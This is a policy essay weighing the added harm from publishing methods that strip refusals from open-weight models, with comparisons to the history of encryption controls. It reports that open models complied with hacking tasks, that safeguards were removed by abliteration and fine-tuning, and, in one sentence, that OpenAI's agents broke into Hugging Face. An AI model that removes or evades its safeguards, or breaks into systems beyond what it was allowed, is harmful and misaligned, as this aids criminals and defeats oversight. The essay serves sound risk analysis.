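Open models and recipes have helped researchers find problems, but criminals can download the same files. People who want to restrict open releases point to thousands of altered models online and a recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. These facts count against publishing a way to remove safeguards only if some of the harm would not have happened without the publication.

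### When an altered model adds harm

A removal method creates marginal risk (harm beyond what people could already do) only if someone uses it to remove a safeguard from a model capable enough to help with a crime. A person who means harm must then use the altered model to cause harm that they would not have caused anyway with a search engine, another model or an accomplice.

A simple formula for the added harm is

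$$\Delta H = N\,a\,(s_1 - s_0)\,h$$

where $N$ is the number of people who intend a certain crime, $a$ is the share of them who use an altered model, $s_1$ is their chance of success with it, $s_0$ is their chance with the next best tool, and $h$ is the average harm of a success.

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a fraud and 20% of them switch to an altered model, which raises their chance of success from 10% to 11%. About 22 successful frauds would involve an altered model, but 20 of those would have happened anyway. Counting all 22 would overstate the model's effect elevenfold.

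The same count can also be too low, because the police never learn about many of the crimes. And some people would not have tried without the model, so for them $s_0$ is zero.

### What open-weight models can do

There is strong evidence that open-weight models can help with hacking. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

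The UK AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no security staff watching for intruders, so a real company with good defences would be harder to attack.

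Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that a long run on such a network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. The lower price matters for crimes in which most attempts fail and one success is enough.

Removing a model's refusals need not make it less capable. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) altered a range of open models and compared them with the originals. After the change, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 79.8% on a general knowledge test, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 91.2%. The only consistent loss was on a test of truthfulness, where the largest model in each of five families scored 1.0 to 3.5 points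 lower. Many questions in that test concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

### Thousands of altered models

Safeguard removal has spread beyond laboratories. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer). "Abliterated" is slang for a model that someone has edited to stop it refusing requests. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts the count at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. In September, Guézennec (2026, *IA sans censure (abliterated)*) found 8,159 models carrying the word "abliterated".

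The three counts relied on different labels and searches, so they don't form a reliable growth curve. They also count uploads, and people often upload the same altered model in several file formats. Searching by label misses altered models that have no label. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched 8,608 repositories for modified models, so that figure isn't a count of the modified models it found.

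Even the highest count of altered models is well under 1% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. But neither the total nor the share is a good measure of danger, because one good altered model would be enough for every criminal who wants one.

The counts are better evidence of how easy these models are to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. That seems right, since most people have never trained a model. People also no longer need a powerful computer to use these models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that has removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and other models and lets customers use them through a web browser. The company says it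 aims to help security teams imitate attackers.

Some users have innocent reasons. Guézennec, a French consultant, asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question in his training courses to show what alignment does. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". But some uploaders advertise their models for cyberattacks, and one group boasts that its version of GLM-5.3 produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face took down one such model in October and left others online.

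Advertising a model for crime is some evidence of intent, though the advertiser may only want attention. Download figures would not establish intent either, because they don't distinguish researchers from bored teenagers or people who steal from bank accounts.

### What Arditi's research added

Many of these models build on Andy Arditi's work on refusals. In 2024, he and his colleagues estimated that their method could alter a model with 70 billion weights for less than $5 of computing. The year before, Lermen and colleagues had needed up to $200 for a model of that size. Arditi and his colleagues acknowledged that their work made misuse slightly easier, but they did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open weights, since people already knew how to remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

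The ability was not new. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* reports that uncensored models had been on Hugging Face since at least 2023, so people would have had the knowledge even without the publication. Saving $195 also can't have mattered much to a serious criminal.

The paper may have mattered more to hobbyists, who now supply altered models to everyone else. If the WNYC figures are comparable, the number of altered models rose about tenfold in the two years after the paper. But over the same period, developers released many more models that people could alter, and programmers wrote tools that do this in minutes, so the totals don't show how much of the growth the paper caused.

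Arditi and colleagues also noted that language models posed fairly little risk in 2024, and warned that this could change soon. It has changed, at least for hacking, so someone who publishes a similar saving today can't rely on models being too weak to do much harm. Asked about altered models, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

### Models that refused little to begin with

Nobody needs to remove safeguards from a model that helps with crimes as released. GLM-5.2 is the clearest example. The non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

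AISI had a similar experience with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It described its tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The only exception it mentioned was that DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers tried again.

"Refused none" is too strong as a general description of GLM-5.2, however. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the NIST centre that later tested GLM-5.3, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It still refused most of them when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, without any stated criminal aim.

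The model therefore had a safeguard against people who said they were criminals, but apparently little protection against criminals who didn't say so. Security researchers and criminals ask for much of the same help, so a developer can't fix this without also refusing some honest users. The results were slightly different in biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

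A ban on publishing removal methods would not have stopped a criminal who used GLM-5.2 in this way. The relevant decisions were Zhipu's choices about how to train the model and whether to release its weights. If anything, a published safety recipe is useful to a developer in that position.

Removal made more difference to GLM-5.3, but less than one might expect from its refusal rate. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, editing the weights raised compliance by 36 percentage points over sending ordinary messages, but by only eight over using the extra control that Anthropic's own interface doesn't offer. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, a conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone removing those safeguards.

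The lack of refusals can also help victims of attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, but Hugging Face employs many people who can run an unfamiliar model during an emergency.

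### Reported criminal use

Criminals use open-weight models, but the best-known cases rarely involve a removed safeguard. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to fraudsters in 2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with no safety training. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that relied on one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and linked the software with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. The attackers used the unmodified version of the model, which Hugging Face was running for the public.

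A third case turned out to be a research project rather than a crime. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their experimental prototype. ESET had correctly described what the program could do, but finding a finished program on a public website does not prove that anyone has used it in an attack.

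More recent reports suggest growing interest. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes Russian-language forums where hackers discussed GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release in June 2026. They claimed that very simple tricks were enough to get its help. This fits the centre's finding that the model helped when nobody mentioned a crime, although forum boasts are weak evidence. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who told Axios about the forums, added that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

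The UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced on 24 November 2026 that attacks with AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's report on the announcement mentions cheap open models and illicitly resold access to others as sources. The attacks used familiar methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

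This is the most authoritative evidence of criminal use so far, because it comes from an agency that investigates real attacks. The rise also began at about the time Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights. But the agency's account doesn't separate altered models from ordinary ones, or give the share of attacks that used open models. Buying stolen access to a hosted model gets around its owner's account checks, but doesn't remove the model's refusals.

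The added harm is also hard to estimate because the attackers use familiar methods. If an attacker could have broken into a company without AI, the model mainly saved time. That still adds harm if the attacker uses the time to break into more companies, and the centre's remarks about speed and price suggest that some of this is happening. There is good evidence that criminals use open models, but only weak evidence about how many of their crimes depended on removing a safeguard.

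### Sexual deepfakes

Fake sexual images of real people are the best-documented harm from altered AI models. The images are harmful in themselves, and victims can often find them, recognise themselves and report them. A model's help with hacking does damage only if the hacker then breaks into a computer, and the company attacked may never learn which model the hacker used.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that people had fine-tuned to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and many of the descriptions signalled that the variants were meant for making sexual images without consent. According to a headline that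 accompanies Stokel-Walker's article, Transformer reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians, including a former member of Trump's cabinet.

A variant that depicts one private person is much better evidence of intent than a general chatbot without refusals. Few people have an innocent reason to make a variant that depicts a neighbour, although a film studio might make one of an actor with permission. The download figures still don't show how many images people made or shared.

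In autumn 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make these images offline, where nobody could detect them.

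Even so, "safeguard removal" is a poor description of much of this. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, the most widely used open image model, came with a separate program that blocked sexual pictures, and people who ran the model themselves could run it without that program. The fine-tuning in *Deepfakes on Demand* trained models to reproduce a person's appearance, which added an ability rather than removing a refusal. The evidence is therefore strong that open weights and cheap fine-tuning do some harm, but it has little bearing on papers about how language models refuse.

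Hosted services have caused the same harm. In 2024, a Spanish court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation for spreading fake nude pictures of girls at their schools. They had made the pictures with an app. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X could ask it to edit photographs. The company then restricted the feature, which a developer can't do with a model that users have already downloaded.

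People also made sexual deepfakes before any of these models existed. The security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, nearly all pornographic. But making one then took more skill and many pictures of the victim, which is probably why most victims were celebrities. For a schoolgirl with a few photographs online, the risk before 2022 was close to zero. The added harm from easy-to-use image tools is large on any reasonable estimate, though nobody can divide it exactly between open models and hosted apps.

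### Encrypted wiretaps and locked phones

The American government also cited harm when it wanted to limit encryption. That harm was easier to count, because police know when they can't read a message. Since 2000, the law has required the annual report on court-approved wiretaps to state how often police encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading what they intercepted.

For more than a decade, wiretap reports made the predictions of the 1990s look badly exaggerated. Officials reported no wiretaps defeated by encryption until the report for 2012. In 2014, judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in 25 of them and failed to get past it in four, or about one wiretap in 900.

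Then messaging apps began to encrypt conversations by default. In 2019, encryption defeated more than 400 of about 3,200 wiretaps, or roughly one in eight. Someone judging the policy by the 2005 figures would have concluded that the problem didn't exist. Officials were right that strong encryption would eventually get in their way, but they expected this to happen many years too early.

The wiretap reports give the total number of wiretaps, so a reader can calculate how often encryption mattered. But they leave out seized computers and phones, and police may not apply for a wiretap if they expect to hear nothing useful. A case can also still succeed when encryption defeats a wiretap, since detectives may have witnesses, bank records or the suspect's location.

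The FBI greatly overstated how many locked phones it could not open. Its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly told the public that agents had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 financial year. In May 2018, the FBI admitted to the *Washington Post* that this figure was wrong. The newspaper put the true number at probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which would make the FBI's figure about four to eight times the true one. The error arose because the FBI had drawn on three databases and counted many phones more than once.

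Even the correct number would have been an imperfect measure of harm. In the most famous example, the FBI went to court in 2016 to make Apple help unlock the work phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, then dropped the case after paying an outside company to open the phone.

Counts of altered models have a similar weakness to the FBI's count of locked phones, because one model can appear several times under different names. They are also a less direct measure of harm, since an altered model on Hugging Face may never have been used for anything, whereas the locked phones were part of real investigations.

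AI misuse could also be undercounted. The police can count phones they can't open, but nobody else sees what a person asks a model running on a home computer. The lack of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the early wiretap figures were. Those figures changed a great deal roughly 25 years after PGP made strong encryption freely available, whereas GLM-5.3's weights have been public for about three months.

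### Data that would help

Governments could fairly easily apply the method behind the wiretap reports to AI misuse. Congress obtained the wiretap figures by adding a question to a form that officials already had to fill in. Many companies must already report serious data breaches, and regulators could ask them whether the attacker used AI, which model, and whether someone had altered it. Investigators would often answer "unknown", because attacks from a private computer are hard to trace to a model. But they sometimes recover an attacker's files or chat logs, and even a few hundred confirmed cases would be far better evidence of misuse than a count of labels.

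Hugging Face could publish the number of distinct altered models and compare the downloads of each with those of the original. Companies that sell access to altered models know what their customers ask, so an independent auditor could read a random sample of those requests and estimate how many come from people attacking systems they don't own. That estimate would probably be too low, because customers who expect an audit may behave better or go elsewhere.

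None of this measures $s_1 - s_0$, the difference that removal makes to someone's chance of success. Measuring it takes an experiment in which researchers give similar volunteers the same harmless task, such as breaking into a practice network, and randomly assign them an altered model, the original model or ordinary search tools. The gap in success rates between the two models would show how much the safeguard had reduced people's chance of success, and the gap between the original model and the search tools would show how much the model helped even with its safeguards. If GLM-5.2's results are typical, the gap between the two models may be small for hacking. It could well be larger for biology, where developers have tried harder to make their models refuse.

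## What secrecy and delay achieve when others can find the same thing

Withholding a publication that would help criminals may achieve little if they could get the same knowledge elsewhere. Arditi and his colleagues argued along these lines about their method for removing refusals, and opponents of export controls argued that foreigners already had strong encryption. The argument is often partly true, but how much withholding achieves also depends on how long other people would need to find the same thing. They may need two weeks or fifteen years, and defenders can do far more in fifteen years.

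### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with counterfactual possession, the case in which an attacker would have obtained the knowledge even without the publication. Attackers could discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Publication matters less in that case, and also when attackers lack the skill, money or equipment to use what they read. The value of publication to defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily they can spread it, as it does with software and locks.

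This applies roughly to ciphers and models. For a strong cipher, the "defenders" are the police and intelligence agencies that want to read messages.

| What someone publishes | Would misusers get it anyway? | Can they use it? | Is there a defence? | How hard is it to spread the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong cipher | Probably, within a few years | Yes, once somebody writes a program | Only indirect ones, such as other evidence or users' mistakes | Agencies must work case by case |
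| An attack on a cipher | Sometimes not for many years | Often only with expertise and computing power | Usually a different cipher | Easy before anyone uses the cipher, slow afterwards |
| A recipe that adds safeguards | Much of it is already public | It gives them little help | Developers can withhold harmful examples and current filters | Easy for each developer |
| A method that removes safeguards | Yes, in some form since 2023 | Yes, with a model and some skill | Supervision of hosted fine-tuning, but nothing lasting for open weights | Easy for a hosted service, impossible for downloaded copies |
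| The weights of a capable model | Only when someone else releases a similar model | Yes, with enough hardware | Software patches against hacking, and less against other misuse | Slow, because every organisation must protect itself |

Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most from published research are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A paper on removing safeguards helps a competent programmer who has never trained a model. It adds little for a government laboratory, which could work out a method itself, or for someone who has never written a program. A finished tool also helps less skilled people, and published weights also help people who could not pay for the training.

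Shevlane and Dafoe argue that anyone judging whether secrecy is futile has to count all the likely wrongdoers, most of whom have fewer experts and computers than a state. People who call secrecy futile often mention only the most capable attackers. During the debate over text generators, for example, they pointed out that a hostile state could build its own.

They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. A company can tell its staff to distrust familiar voices, but that would make every honest call harder.

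Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make. If ten groups each publish because the other nine might, they release something they could together have withheld. This is a good rule for people who can influence one another. It is less useful to a laboratory whose rival will publish regardless, because holding back then only delays publication until the rival is ready.

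### The secret discovery of public-key cryptography

The best-known case of independent discovery in cryptography began at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to distribute and look after huge numbers of secret keys. Everyone assumed that two people needed to share a secret before they could communicate securely.

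James Ellis, a GCHQ employee, had no reason to look for a way to communicate securely without a shared secret, because it seemed impossible. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report, which he describes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he had made it himself. The system was impractical, but it showed Ellis that no shared secret was needed if the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed he wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and in a few minutes he proved that it could in theory. He wrote an internal report in January 1970.

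Ellis's colleagues found practical methods. Malcolm Williamson's simplest one lets two people agree on a key in public. They both know a small number $x$ and a large prime number $q$. One person chooses a secret number $a$ and sends the remainder of $x^a$ after division by $q$. The other chooses $b$ and sends the remainder of $x^b$. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both get the same result:

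$$(x^b)^a \equiv (x^a)^b \equiv x^{ab} \pmod q$$

For example, suppose $x=5$, $q=23$, $a=4$ and $b=3$. The two people send 4 and 10, and both calculate 18. An eavesdropper could easily find the secret numbers by trying every possibility, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when $q$ has many hundreds of digits.

Williamson described the method in an internal report in August 1976, although Ellis writes that he had thought of it much earlier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same method that November. Another colleague, Clifford Cocks, wrote up what was essentially the RSA method in November 1973, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT circulated their version in April 1977. Secrecy therefore kept Ellis's basic idea from the public for about six years and Cocks's method for less than three and a half.

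GCHQ seems to have gained little from this head start. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that when Diffie later visited Ellis, Ellis told him, "you people made much more of it than we did". Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, made a similar admission at MIT in *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), where he credits academics and the internet industry with the invention's enormous effect and concedes that the agency was not keen to share. He adds that the high cost of computing made public-key methods difficult to develop at first. Earlier publication would therefore have helped the public less than the dates suggest, since few people had a computer or a network to protect.

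According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, GCHQ did not officially disclose its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, some 21 years after the basic idea had become public. By then, secrecy could no longer keep the method from anyone. Ellis had died a few weeks before the disclosure.

The case supports the futility argument, but one case can't show how long secrets usually last. IBM and the NSA kept the differential cryptanalysis attack secret for about 15 years. Historians also can't count secrets that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed. Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, later claimed that the agency had known of public-key cryptography ten years before Diffie and Hellman, but CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* reports that he gave no evidence.

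### What the surveys of foreign products counted

Critics of American export controls tried to show that people abroad could get encryption without American exports by counting foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found 18 months earlier. At least 167 used one of five ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a party to the dispute, partly funded the work, but the researchers listed the products so that others could check them.

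A product's existence doesn't show that many people use it. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets. Buyers also had no easy way to judge how strong a product's encryption was, and according to the same study, some foreign products might be weaker than their labels claimed.

The controls helped create some of the competition. A German company called Brokat started selling stronger encryption to German banks than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. A government may justify a new control by pointing out that there are no foreign substitutes, but several may appear within a few years.

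*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey when governments were considering compulsory back doors. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Few products from the 1999 survey were still on the list, so the supply had continued even as individual companies came and went.

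Some suppliers could also move. When the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt stopped work in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued with their own versions of its code. Schneier and colleagues conclude that a clever criminal could easily switch to a product without a back door. This is probably true of people who know they are under suspicion. Schneier and colleagues concede that a back door would still catch ignorant or lazy people, though they expect the police to catch most of those anyway.

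Inman came to think that the availability of strong encryption mattered less than the NSA had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that outside governments there was a supply of strong encryption "but no demand for it". Foreign users encrypted fewer of their messages than the agency had predicted. The case for the controls is weaker because the harm arrived slowly, but so is the claim that they were futile, since many people who could have switched to a strong product did not bother.

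### How far open models trail

For models, the nearest equivalent to a foreign product is an open-weight model as capable as the closed one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It had earlier found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks, ranging from beginner level to the level of an expert with ten years' experience. It allowed five attempts at each task, then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

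The estimate applies only to hacking, and AISI thinks the open models would have scored slightly higher with more effort to get the best out of them. The gap may be wider on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models, tested without their safeguards, did so on 20 tasks on average.

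Such a gap can close quickly. In Zhipu's own tests on the benchmark that supplied those tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched about two months later, scored 54.4%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Not everyone used that time. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, good security practice would have stopped nearly all of that autumn's attacks using AI agents, but many organisations had not adopted it.

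### How much time a delay buys

A developer who plans to keep something secret for a year will not always get a year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that other people rediscover it at a constant rate and take six months on average. The chance that someone finds it in the next month is then about 15%, however long it has already been secret. With an average rediscovery time $T$ and a planned delay $D$, the secret lasts for an average of

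$$\int_0^D e^{-t/T}\,dt = T\left(1-e^{-D/T}\right)$$

If $T$ is 6 months and $D$ is 12 months, this comes to $6(1-e^{-2})$, or about 5.2 months.

| Planned delay | Average time it stays secret | Chance it stays secret throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13.5 days | 93% |
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 14% |
| 24 months | 5.9 months | 2% |

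A short delay keeps a finding secret for nearly the full length of the delay. Extending a delay from one year to two adds only about three weeks of secrecy on average, but honest researchers have to wait the whole extra year.

The right length of delay also depends on how long the repair takes. If it takes three months, the developer has a 61% chance of finishing before anyone else finds the problem, and little reason to stay silent once most people have installed the repair. If it takes two years, someone else will almost certainly find the problem first, so the developer has to warn people early, even if it withholds the details.

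The calculation also supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to think about the whole field. The six-month average could come from six independent groups that would each need 36 months on average. If three of them agree to keep quiet for the year, the average time until one of the others publishes rises to 12 months, and a 12-month delay yields about 7.6 months of secrecy instead of 5.2.

The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. A discovery becomes easier as computers get cheaper and related work appears, and people search harder once they know there is something to find. Ellis thought of his proof within minutes of asking a question that for years nobody had thought worth asking. A company that announces a striking result and withholds the method may therefore have less time than it expects. Its lead over open models, measured the way AISI does, doesn't show how long the secret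 will last, because rivals can match a model's overall ability without finding a particular secret, or learn the secret from an employee who changes jobs.

### Voluntary review at the NSA

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from Joseph Meyer warning that the cryptography talks at its coming conference at Cornell University might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Inman denied the agency was behind the letter and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own.

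Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but warned him, as Corrigan-Gibbs tells it, that the university could not go to prison in his place. In October, Hellman presented the work of two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action.

Inman then tried to reach an agreement with researchers. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which had nine members, including the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and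 the President's science adviser would choose the other three. Nobody had to take part or accept the result.

George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, voted against it. The government had placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and withdrawn it a few months later after protests. He argued that reviewers could not clearly separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

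Contemporaries disagreed about whether the scheme worked. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The NSA had objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984) called the scheme a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored", a phrase taken from a book published in 1982, when the scheme had barely begun. Cryptographers wrote fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a respectable number. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of submissions. None of these figures includes the papers that authors chose not to submit, which may have been the ones that would have worried the agency most.

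Reviewers can recognise a dangerous detail more easily than an important new idea. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The agency had already missed RSA at the proposal stage, when it approved a government grant that Rivest used to develop it. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, his proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

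Delay had some value for the NSA because the agency replaced equipment slowly. Wallerstein reports that some of its machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and that it expected new ones to stay in use until 2030. But a few months' notice of a paper can't protect a machine for decades. The notice also didn't help businesses that needed encryption. Inman, with the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter in mind, told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies' secrets.

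The scheme lasted about ten years, until cryptography had too many uses for the scheme to remain workable. Wallerstein had already doubted that other fields could copy it. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a government agency that understood the subject. AI researchers probably write more papers in a day than cryptographers then wrote in a year. Reviewers could still handle a much narrower category of work, such as new tools for removing safeguards, but researchers would have to submit it voluntarily.

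### Merkle's paper

One uncooperative reader can end a voluntary delay. In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper about fast encryption in software. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox showed it to the NSA, which preferred that the company not publish it. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. Xerox insisted that the request was real but said it had decided not to publish for business reasons.

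Merkle had also given the paper to several colleagues for comment. One of them passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. Gilmore argued that the methods would help people detect viruses in programs they downloaded and stop eavesdroppers from stealing passwords. Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Xerox did not sue, and Gilmore had committed no crime.

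Gilmore made a decision that belonged to Merkle and Xerox, but publishing the paper exposed the work to testing. The paper included Snefru, which produces a short fingerprint of a file. *$1,000 reward for breaking Snefru 2.0* (Merkle, 1990) invited others to attack a revised version the following February. Biham and Shamir soon broke a fast form of it with differential cryptanalysis. If Snefru had stayed inside Xerox and a few customers had come to rely on it, the flaw might have gone undetected for much longer.

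### GPT-2 and GLM-5.3

OpenAI brought planned delay to language models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released progressively larger versions and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

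That August, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that delays in computer security often last only about a month. OpenAI released the original in November, so nine months of planned delay had kept the model secret for about six months.

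The copy shows that two capable students could reproduce the model, but not that spammers would have. Gokaslan's comparison with software is also weak, because a vendor can use a month's delay to write a patch, but no patch could stop readers from believing convincing text.

Defenders mainly used the time to study detection. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help recognise such text. But if an attacker ran Grover's detector first and kept only the articles that passed, those articles were harder to catch until the team retrained the detector on many new examples. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very useful to criminals.

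Zhipu chose a much shorter delay for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when the danger was far better established. It held back the weights for two weeks and, during that time, gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Zhipu's models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that the company rated critical or high severity.

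Zhipu announced that total at the start of the two-week hold, so it isn't evidence of what the hold achieved. Software makers often need weeks to write a patch, and their customers need longer to install it, so nobody could have dealt with 1,000 serious flaws in that time. Zhipu's partners may have fixed some of the worst, but the hold probably did no more than give a few organisations a head start.

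The hold also did little to make the weights safer after release, since Anthropic later removed the refusals using few resources. Zhipu acknowledged from the start that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement. This gives defenders more time, but only until somebody releases a comparable open-weight model.

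### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

AI developers now make discoveries in cryptography, so they, like the NSA before them, have to decide whether to withhold findings that others could also make. For the signature scheme HAWK, giving the designers a few weeks' notice before publication was enough, because nobody was using the scheme yet.

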